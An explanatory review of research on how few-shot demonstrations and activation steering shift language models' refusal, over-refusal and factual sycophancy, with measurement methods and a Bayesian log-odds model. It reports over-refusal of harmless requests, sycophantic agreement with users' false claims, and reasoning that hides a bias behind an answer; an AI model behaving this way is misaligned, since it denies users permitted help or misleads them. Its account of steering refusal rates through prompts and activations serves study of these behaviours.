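# Effects of few-shot demonstrations on refusal and sycophancy in language models

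## What demonstrations, refusal and sycophancy are, and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train such models to act as assistants, and the training shapes much of their behavior, including which requests they refuse and how readily they contradict a user who is wrong. The prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers, also affects the answer. A simple way to use the prompt is to include a few example requests with their answers, each of which researchers call a demonstration, or a shot. Demonstrations first drew attention as a way to raise scores on tasks such as translation and arithmetic, but they can also change whether a model refuses a request and whether it goes along with a user's false belief.

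### How a chat model reads a prompt

A language model processes a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how software joins the messages into one string and adds control tokens that mark where each message begins and who it is from. The system message, or system prompt, usually comes first and holds standing instructions, in most cases from the developer. User messages come from the person and assistant messages from the model. For many models, the software then adds a final marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. The markers differ even between models built on the same base, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong ones.

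To make a demonstration, the prompt's writer therefore only has to write a user message and an assistant reply and place both before the real request. The pair has the same form as a real exchange. *Chat Templates*, a manual page for the model-testing program lm-evaluation-harness, gives this layout of alternating messages as the default for chat models, with an option to switch it off. *Prompting best practices*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, instead suggests wrapping examples in labelled tags, which can all go inside one message. Another version of the guide recommends three to five examples.

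The names for prompts with different numbers of demonstrations go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, and a one-shot prompt has one demonstration. "Few-shot" originally meant as many demonstrations as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in, typically 10 to 100. It now tends to mean up to about ten, while "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds, or hundreds to thousands in *AdapShot* (2026). None of these prompts changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone is called in-context learning, although Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns anything new from the demonstrations or only recognises a pattern from its training.

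Suppose a user asks what causes the seasons on Earth and adds that it is probably the changing distance to the Sun. The right answer is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this question to illustrate their test in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. The question is shown below under three prompts, with invented demonstrations.

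| Prompt | What comes before the question about the seasons |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing |
| Two correcting demonstrations | A user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant replies that it is Canberra. A user thinks that spiders have six legs, and the assistant replies that they have eight. |
| Two agreeing demonstrations | A user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant confirms it. A user thinks that spiders have six legs, and the assistant confirms it. |

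The two sets of demonstrations contain the same questions and user mistakes. Only the assistant's replies differ, so a consistent difference in the model's answers about the seasons must come from those replies. A comparison with the zero-shot prompt is less controlled, because demonstrations also make the prompt longer and give the model a pattern to follow. Chen, Feng and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which the assistant corrects the user. Their other kind, which they call honest agreement, differs from the agreeing demonstrations in the table because the user is right, and the assistant agrees and gives its reasoning.

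### Refusal, compliance and over-refusal

A model refuses a request when it declines it and complies when it attempts it. The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the model declines, and the compliance rate is one minus the refusal rate. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

Some replies fall between refusal and compliance. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled the replies of five model set-ups by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. One of their examples of partial refusal is a reply that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time there. They counted a reply that only offered alternatives as a full refusal, and any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused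 38% of their harmless requests and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

Labelling by hand is slow, so Röttger and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. A phrase match counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with stock words such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It wrongly counted some advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with condolences. It also misses refusals in unexpected wording. On harmful requests, the annotators found that one version of the model Mistral 7B fully refused 23.5% and partly refused 12.5%, while the phrase match found refusals in only 7.5%. The other method used GPT-4 as a classifier, with the category definitions in its prompt. It missed most partial refusals and refused to label 11 of the most harmful replies. Both methods ranked the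 set-ups in broadly the same order as the annotators did, but got the exact rates wrong. The models date from 2023 and their rates are out of date, but a gap of a few points between two experiments with different scorers still means little.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out that evaluations also often wrongly score clarifying questions as refusals. Their classifier had separate categories for clarification and for safe partial help. It received only the reply, not the prompt, so the instructions being tested could not bias its labels.

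Demonstrations may also distort refusal rates measured by phrase matching. A model prompted with several refusals in the same stock wording may well reuse that wording. Phrase matching would then detect a larger share of its refusals than in the zero-shot condition, even if the true refusal rate had not changed.

### Two kinds of test set

Some test sets, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, contain harmful requests that a model should decline. Others, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, measure over-refusal with harmless requests that sound harmful. XSTest has 250 of these, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), and another asks about violent acts in video games. XSTest also has 200 harmful requests, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process is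 changed to one about killing a person.

An experiment on refusal needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones despite being useless. Harmless requests alone would miss the opposite failure. The same version of Mistral 7B fully or partly refused fewer than 2% of XSTest's harmless requests, but it also fully complied with 64% of the harmful ones.

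Gupta and Tanwisuth make the point exact with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer raises the alarm. Let R be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (z of 50% is zero). Then

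discriminability: d′ = z(R) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(R) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better, while a lower c means only that it refuses more readily. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If a change to its prompt raises those rates to 96% and 21%, d′ stays at 2.56 and c drops to −0.47. The model refuses more often but distinguishes the two kinds of request no better. A test with only harmful requests would make this change look like an improvement. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern when they varied the system prompts of 13 models. The prompts mainly changed c, and their effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. They did not vary demonstrations.

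### Factual sycophancy and its neighbours

Sycophancy is a loose term for several ways of pleasing a user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia even when asked neutrally, giving the same answer to a user who shares the mistake doesn't count as sycophancy. A test therefore has to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken view. Shapira and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version, then had the user endorse the wrong option that another model picked as the most plausible.

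*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flattery, or sycophantic praise, from sycophantic agreement and studies only agreement. Praise and reassurance often involve no checkable fact, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human replies to the same requests for advice and measures how much more often the model validates the person asking.

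Giving way under pushback is closer to factual sycophancy but still distinct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) let a model answer and then told it, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" That challenge names no alternative, so a model can abandon a correct answer without adopting any view of the user's. In three small open models, Chen, Ying and colleagues found that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" acted through different sets of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The heads for stated opinions were also involved when the user proposed a wrong answer in a second message, after the model had already given the right one, so the distinction depends on whether the user names an answer. A prompt that prevents one of these behaviours may therefore not prevent the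 other.

### Sycophancy and honesty rates

Let N be the number of questions in a test. Let S be the number of answers that match the user's wrong suggestion, H the number that match the answer the model gives when nobody suggests anything, and O the number of all other answers, including refusals. Then

sycophancy rate = S / N

honesty rate = H / N

with S + H + O = N. The two rates add up to 100% only if O is zero. In this invented example a model faces 200 questions under each of the three prompts described earlier.

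| Prompt | Honest | Sycophantic | Other | Honesty rate | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 100 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Correcting demonstrations | 110 | 40 | 50 | 55% | 20% |
| Agreeing demonstrations | 60 | 130 | 10 | 30% | 65% |

The correcting demonstrations halve the sycophancy rate, but the honesty rate barely rises because most of the answers that stopped being sycophantic were scored as "other". *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) guards against this by letting models answer "uncertain" and tracking each type of change in answer separately. A model that shifts from correct to uncertain has lost a correct answer without agreeing with the user. Coarser scoring hides these changes. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses keyword matching to score each reply 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for something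 in between, so an average of 0.5 could mean constant hedging or an even split between agreement and disagreement. Its prompts also ask about opinions, so the result does not measure factual sycophancy.

An "honest" answer, in the technical sense used here, can be false if the model's own unprompted answer was false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise records whether a model changes its answer, rather than how often it agrees, to keep accuracy and honesty separate.

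A low sycophancy rate is ambiguous in the same way as a high refusal rate. Shapira and colleagues ran a test in which half of the suggestions were right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to users was a general reluctance to change its answer.

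### Activation steering

Demonstrations work through the prompt, whereas activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs. Each layer of a model turns the text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. An experimenter records the activations for examples of a behaviour, such as agreeing with mistaken users, and for examples of its opposite. The average difference between the two is a steering vector, which the experimenter can add to the activations when the model next answers a question. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method, adds the vector at a single layer. A multiplier sets the strength, and a negative multiplier pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. Like demonstrations, steering leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chat service do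 not have.

### Differences between rates, and the right baseline

A difference in percentage points is one percentage subtracted from another. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that models validated people seeking advice in 72% of cases and human respondents did so in 22%, a gap of 50 percentage points, although the first figure is more than three times the second. Some experiments instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 72% is almost the same size as a rise from 95% to 98% (0.94 and 0.95, with natural logarithms).

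Measuring any such difference requires a zero-shot baseline in the same format as the few-shot prompt, with the same question wording, control tokens and required form of answer. Chen, Feng and colleagues, for instance, use software that looks for a fixed closing phrase naming the chosen option. The demonstrations contain that phrase, so if the zero-shot prompt did not specify it, they could move answers out of the "other" column just by showing the model how to end its answer.

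In Chen, Feng and colleagues' results, the measured gain from demonstrations can depend heavily on the baseline. On a test built from requests for feedback, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, with no examples and no steering, has an honesty rate of 18.1% in their few-shot results and 56.9% in their CAA results. Eight honest-agreement demonstrations raised it to 74.3%, a gain of 56 points over the first baseline and 17 over the second. They do not explain why the baselines differ. Several pairs of figures in their few-shot results also repeat exactly under different prompts, which is another reason to treat gains over the lower baseline with caution.

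## What a few examples do to accuracy on reasoning tasks

Research on reasoning tasks also matters for refusal and sycophancy because these tasks have known right answers, which make it easier to tell whether demonstrations taught a model a method or only what an answer should look like.

### One problem, with and without the steps

A demonstration shows what form an answer should take and usually makes the kind of task clear. If it includes working, it may also supply a method. In one widely used demonstration, from Wei and colleagues (2022), workers plant trees in a grove of 15, which then has 21, and the question is how many they planted. Suppose the model is then asked how many rolls a baker has after baking 24, selling 15 and baking another 12. The table shows the demonstration once with only the answer and once with the steps included, each with an invented reply to the baker question.

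| Demonstration | Answer shown for the trees | Reply about the rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The answer is 6. | The answer is 21. |
| With steps | The grove went from 15 trees to 21, and 21 − 15 = 6. The answer is 6. | After the sale, 24 − 15 = 9 rolls remain, and 9 + 12 = 21. The answer is 21. |

Both versions lead the model to end with the same phrase and a number. After the plain version, the model has to do the subtraction and the addition internally before it writes the answer. After the worked version, it writes 9 first and then predicts the rest from text that includes that 9. It still has to adapt the method, because the problem about trees needs one operation and the problem about rolls needs two.

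Researchers call such written-out steps a chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues (2022) elicited them without demonstrations by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A fair test of worked demonstrations therefore compares them with a zero-shot prompt that also asks for steps.

### Early results

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. With few-shot prompts, it sometimes rivalled models trained further on the task, though it still struggled on some datasets. Wei and colleagues then added reasoning steps to the demonstrations and reported significant gains on harder problems. Later studies often reuse Wei and colleagues' eight worked examples for GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems that typically take three or four steps.

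It was less clear what the models were using from the demonstrations. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models demonstrations with random labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy dropped only marginally on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format mattered more. When a model had no other way to know the possible labels, even replacing them with random English words worked significantly better than leaving the labels out.

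Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that the analysis behind this finding does not extend to reasoning problems. The finding is also limited to random labels, which, unlike consistently wrong demonstrations, contain no rule for a model to follow.

Recent models can pick up a rule from demonstrations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives models a prompt that traces a path through a graph of fruit names and asks them to name the fruit two steps to the right. The experimenters turned reasoning off or set it low and capped replies at 16 tokens. GPT-6.1-Terra, one of the three commercial models, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. All three did clearly worse when the path was scrambled, so they were not simply ruling out unlikely fruit.

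### How much of the gain is format

Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of demonstrations on GSM8K came from the scoring. Their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box, but common scoring software took the last number in the reply as the answer, so a zero-shot reply could contain the right answer and still be marked wrong. Demonstrations raised the score by showing the model how to end its reply. Once the software read the number in the box, zero-shot prompts scored higher than any of the few-shot prompts had.

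The same team also masked parts of the demonstrations, still using the old scoring. Accuracy fell as they masked more, but the demonstrations still helped when only "So the answer is" was left unmasked. When they masked that phrase too, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level.

They then scored every prompt the corrected way and used seven methods to choose eight demonstrations, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. For recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series, accuracy with demonstrations was mostly the same as or lower than with a zero-shot prompt. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still gained significantly. The later results are compatible with the early ones because worked demonstrations helped models that could not reliably produce the steps themselves, and newer models have seen many such solutions in training.

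Cheng, Pan and colleagues argue that strong models largely ignore demonstrations, but their own error counts show that demonstrations did affect LLaMA3.1-8B's answers. They found that replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually made little difference, and that the models' attention to the demonstrations was low. With eight demonstrations, LLaMA3.1-8B made only one fewer error on GSM8K than with none, but about half of the questions it failed were different. It failed 91 questions both times, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them. Some of this difference may be the effect of any change to a prompt, which the experiment did not separate out.

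Classification results can also mix up format and accuracy. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false labels. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.53 with no demonstrations to 0.86 with one, but fell back to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.91 with none to 0.64 with two, even after the experimenters fixed software that had misread its longer replies. However, two demonstrations can cover only two of the four categories, and the experimenters always listed demonstrations in category order, so the prompt may have drawn answers towards the categories shown.

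### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models are further trained, often with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply. This training teaches the step-by-step reasoning that demonstrations with worked solutions once supplied.

The first such model was OpenAI's o1. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that five demonstrations significantly lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, over three runs. Without demonstrations, the model scored 96.0%. GPT-4 Turbo had reached 90.2% only with an elaborate prompt that used selected worked demonstrations and a vote over several answers. On other medical tests, demonstrations affected o1-preview inconsistently but lowered its accuracy on average.

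Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of their reasoning model. They advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. When they describe changing the few-shot prompts of three benchmarks to zero-shot, they say more cautiously that worked demonstrations "may hurt" R1. OpenAI is more open to few-shot prompting for its own reasoning models. Willison, a software developer, quotes its guide as recommending "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed".

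In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in accuracy from demonstrations under conditions that should have favoured them. They tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with R1's full reasoning to use as demonstrations. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the losses were 1–5% with one demonstration and 4–8% with three.

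Ge, Liu and colleagues found the opposite in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), using models from the same DeepSeek family. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (10.0%) with no demonstrations, 17 (56.7%) with one and 13 (43.3%) with five.

A weak baseline probably explains the conflict. DeepSeek reports 72.6% for this model on the same test, well above even the best few-shot score. Ge and colleagues put each problem in a bare layout with the words "Question" and "Answer". They also had the model always choose the most probable next token, a setting that Guo and colleagues avoided because it makes long reasoning more repetitive. The zero-shot replies seem to show such repetition, with an average of 414 reflections such as "Wait", against fewer than 3 with five demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have compensated for a bad set-up rather than improved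 the model's mathematics. The 8-billion-weight model had a slightly different layout and a stronger baseline of 36.7%. Five demonstrations lowered its accuracy on four of six test sets, including AIME, where it fell to 23.3%.

Other comparisons from 2026 show smaller effects in both directions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would do better. Three demonstrations changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. These differences are too small to establish that demonstrations help less as a model reasons more, though their order fits that idea. With demonstrations, a later version of R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98% on the logic puzzles of *Absurd World* (2026), which change the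 rules of everyday situations.

Demonstrations can also improve performance. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations typically improved GPT-5.2's text classification by 1–3%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. On the spelling-type tasks of *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode rose from 81.9% with one demonstration to 88.6% with four. With reasoning off, it scored higher, at 89.9% with one and 95.2% with four.

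Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, though only for small open models. They drew three demonstrations at random from a pool of successful model-written solutions and repeated every experiment five times. In most tasks, the zero-shot prompt asked for step-by-step work. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with demonstrations.

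| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Retrieval (MiddleMatch) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Multi-step tasks in apps (AppWorld) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

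The same kind of prompt raised one model's mathematics score by 10 points and lowered another's by 19. Scores moved in the same direction for all three models only on the last two tasks, and the gains on AppWorld are about the size of the variation between runs. The drop on IFBench matters for behavioural experiments because demonstrations that make a model worse at following instructions could also weaken the effect of a system prompt.

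### Why demonstrations can lower accuracy

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that the model imitates a method worse than its own. There is good evidence that models copy the length of the reasoning they see. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, generally scored higher on MATH-500 when the demonstrations contained longer solutions. On harder problems, demonstrations could make the model's reasoning too short, so the developers switched to zero-shot prompts. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, many correct few-shot answers had only about 100 tokens of reasoning. But short or weak demonstrations cannot explain the losses that Wang and colleagues measured, because their demonstrations were long solutions from R1, and two of the models had been trained on that same kind of text.

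Wang and colleagues instead blame copying and a failure to transfer the method. In one of their cases, the demonstration forbids adjacent pairs, while the real problem forbids choosing a chair together with both of its neighbours. The model wrongly applied the rule about pairs to the chairs.

Their main example of copying is less convincing. The problem asks about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 once each and are divisible by 22, and the model concludes, as in the demonstration, that two groups of four digits each add up to 18. That step is correct, so any error the model made must be elsewhere. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums of alternate digits to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even because the total is even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, which is impossible,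 so both sums must be 18.

A further experiment gives better support. Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration and had the model answer from only the question and its reasoning. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary one-shot prompting but lower than with zero-shot prompting. The demonstration therefore lowers accuracy both while the model reasons and while it writes its final answer.

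Another method has the model compare the example problem with the new one, note what carries over, and then solve the new one without seeing the example's solution. This raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 42.0% to 48.0%. Much of that gain may come from the extra computation, because a majority vote over three zero-shot answers reached 46.7%.

Demonstrations may also do harm just by adding text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models a problem either alone or after something irrelevant, such as a passage of Shakespeare or an earlier exchange about another problem. The earlier exchange closely resembles a single demonstration. It shortened Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning on GPQA Diamond by 74%, though accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell more, from 81.6% to 73.2%. On olympiad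 problems, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.0%.

The models seem to check their work less. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The partial reasoning was the same in both cases, so the irrelevant text caused the difference. On MATH-500, irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 53%, but shortened its replies by only 19% when reasoning was off. This stronger effect in reasoning mode could explain why reasoning models lose accuracy even when the demonstrations are good.

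However, demonstrations don't always distract models. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a multilingual mathematics test, eight demonstrations raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy by only 0.8 points on the original problems but by more than 5 points when the problems contained irrelevant details. The paper tested only this model because others had often done worse with demonstrations.

Format mismatch explains false gains better than it explains real losses. It accounts for the gains under the original GSM8K scoring and probably for those of Ge and colleagues. It can also create a false loss when demonstrations change the form of a reply and the scorer fails to read it. This happened to Dwivedi and Soni, but their scores for Llama 3.3 70B stayed low after the repair, so format was not the whole cause.

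### Copied answer patterns in behavioural tests

Demonstrations can also teach a model an unwanted pattern. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice demonstrations so that the right answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally explain their answers more faithfully than other models, but can still leave out a bias that affected the answer, even with ordinary prompts. An experimenter therefore can't rule out a copied pattern by reading the model's explanation.

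The pattern in the demonstrations may influence a model more when it answers without reasoning first. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), models inferred a pattern from demonstrations more accurately when they answered directly than when they reasoned first, partly because the reasoning put more text between the demonstrations and the answer. If refusal or sycophancy changes when reasoning is turned on, the cause could therefore be a change in how strongly the model follows the demonstrations.

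A prompt in which every demonstration ends in a refusal has the same structure as a multiple-choice prompt in which every answer is A. If the model then refuses harmful requests more often, it may have become better at recognising harm, or it may just be repeating the pattern. This is another reason to include harmless requests in a test of refusal, and users who are right in a test of sycophancy.

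## How examples shift behaviour, and how steering adds to them

A prompt full of refusals may make a model refuse more. One statistical account of in-context learning treats each demonstration as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. It gives numerical answers about whether twenty demonstrations will have more effect than ten, and what happens when the model is also steered through its activations.

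### Demonstrations as evidence

The account is based on Bayes' rule, which specifies how to revise a probability given new evidence. In the example about the seasons, two demonstrations show the assistant confirming a user's mistakes. Without these demonstrations, the model gives a high probability to continuing as an assistant that corrects mistakes and a low probability to continuing as one that agrees with them. These starting probabilities are the prior. An agreeable assistant would be far more likely than a correcting one to produce the two replies, so the replies raise the probability of agreement. The revised probability, or posterior, then shapes the answer about the seasons. Researchers often call these probabilities the model's beliefs, which is shorthand for a pattern in its outputs.

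Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea its mathematical form. They start from the fact that most documents stick to one subject and format. A short biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that identifies the text as a biography predicts the next words better. Training therefore rewards inferring a hidden "concept" behind a text. When a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model can infer the concept that the lines share and continue with "Polish". In symbols,

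p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each concept implies its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much weight that prediction gets. Xie and colleagues proved that, as demonstrations accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially towards zero, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the rest. The proof covers artificial text generated by a simple random process, not chat models. Small networks they trained on such text reproduced some behaviours of real models, including sensitivity to the order of demonstrations and cases where zero-shot prompts worked better than few-shot ones.

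### One formula for demonstrations and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the account to chat models and added steering to it. They consider a behaviour c, such as answering in line with some personality trait, and its complement c′, which is any other behaviour. With x for the prompt, Bayes' rule becomes a sum when written in log-odds:

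log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior. The second measures how much better c accounts for the demonstrations than c′ does. Their final formula fills in both terms and adds one for steering:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of demonstrations, all of which show the behaviour |
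| m | Steering strength, positive or negative |
| a | Change in log-odds per unit of steering strength |
| b | Log-odds with no demonstrations and no steering |
| γ | How strongly the demonstrations count as evidence |
| α | How quickly further demonstrations lose force, between 0 and 1 |

The experimenter chooses N and m and estimates the other four numbers from the model's answers. The probability of the behaviour is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

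Real models gain less from each further demonstration, so the last term grows as γN^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues start from a simpler case, in which every demonstration is an independent piece of evidence that adds the same amount, and the term is γN. Earlier work on many-shot prompts found that a model's error on the nth answer in a prompt (its negative log-probability) falls towards a floor, and that the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. Adding up terms of size A/n^α from the first demonstration to the Nth gives roughly [A/(1−α)] × N^(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α). If α is 0.5, N^(1−α) is the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations.

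This slowdown is an empirical observation and does not follow from Bayes' rule. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) use the same curve in *Belief or Circuitry?* and attribute the diminishing returns to correlated observations. That is plausible for demonstrations of a behaviour, since a tenth refusal adds little information to the first nine.

The steering term depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. If the log-odds of a behaviour increase linearly along that direction, adding m copies of the steering vector changes them by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Because this change does not depend on the demonstrations, Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as altering the prior. The formula cannot confirm that interpretation, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would change the sum in the same way.

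The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the behaviour is already at least as likely as not with no demonstrations at all.

### A worked case

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, all invented values. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N. The table shows the probability of the behaviour without steering and with steering that raises or lowers the log-odds by 2.

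| Demonstrations | Steering worth −2 | No steering | Steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, and the sixteenth adds only 0.13. But the probability rises by 10 percentage points over the first four demonstrations and by 38 over the next twelve, because log-odds well below zero all correspond to probabilities close to zero. An experiment with four demonstrations would show a modest effect and miss the steep part of the curve.

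Without steering, the crossover is at 16 demonstrations. Steering worth +2 lowers it by 12, to 4, but steering worth −2 raises it by 20, to 36.

The gain from steering in percentage points also depends heavily on how often the model already shows the behaviour. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds produces a gain of 10 points with no demonstrations, 38 points with four and less than 2 points with 64. The effects of demonstrations and steering add up in log-odds, but an experimenter who looked only at percentage points could conclude that demonstrations first strengthen steering and then cancel it.

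### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The demonstrations were chat exchanges in which the assistant answered in character. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by repeating one word.

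The experimenters tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with 0 to 128 demonstrations in the prompt. They combined 25 demonstration counts with 29 steering strengths and, for each combination, averaged the probability of the in-character answer over 100 random sets of demonstrations. The four fitted numbers for each model and persona therefore had to match 725 averages.

To check the formula's predictions, the researchers left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the personas, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

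These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The probabilities run from almost 0 to almost 1, so any S-shaped curve that rises in about the right place will correlate strongly with them. The missing results also came from personas the experimenters had already used to fit the formula. The test shows that demonstrations and steering combine in a regular way, but not that anyone can calculate in advance how many demonstrations a new behaviour will need.

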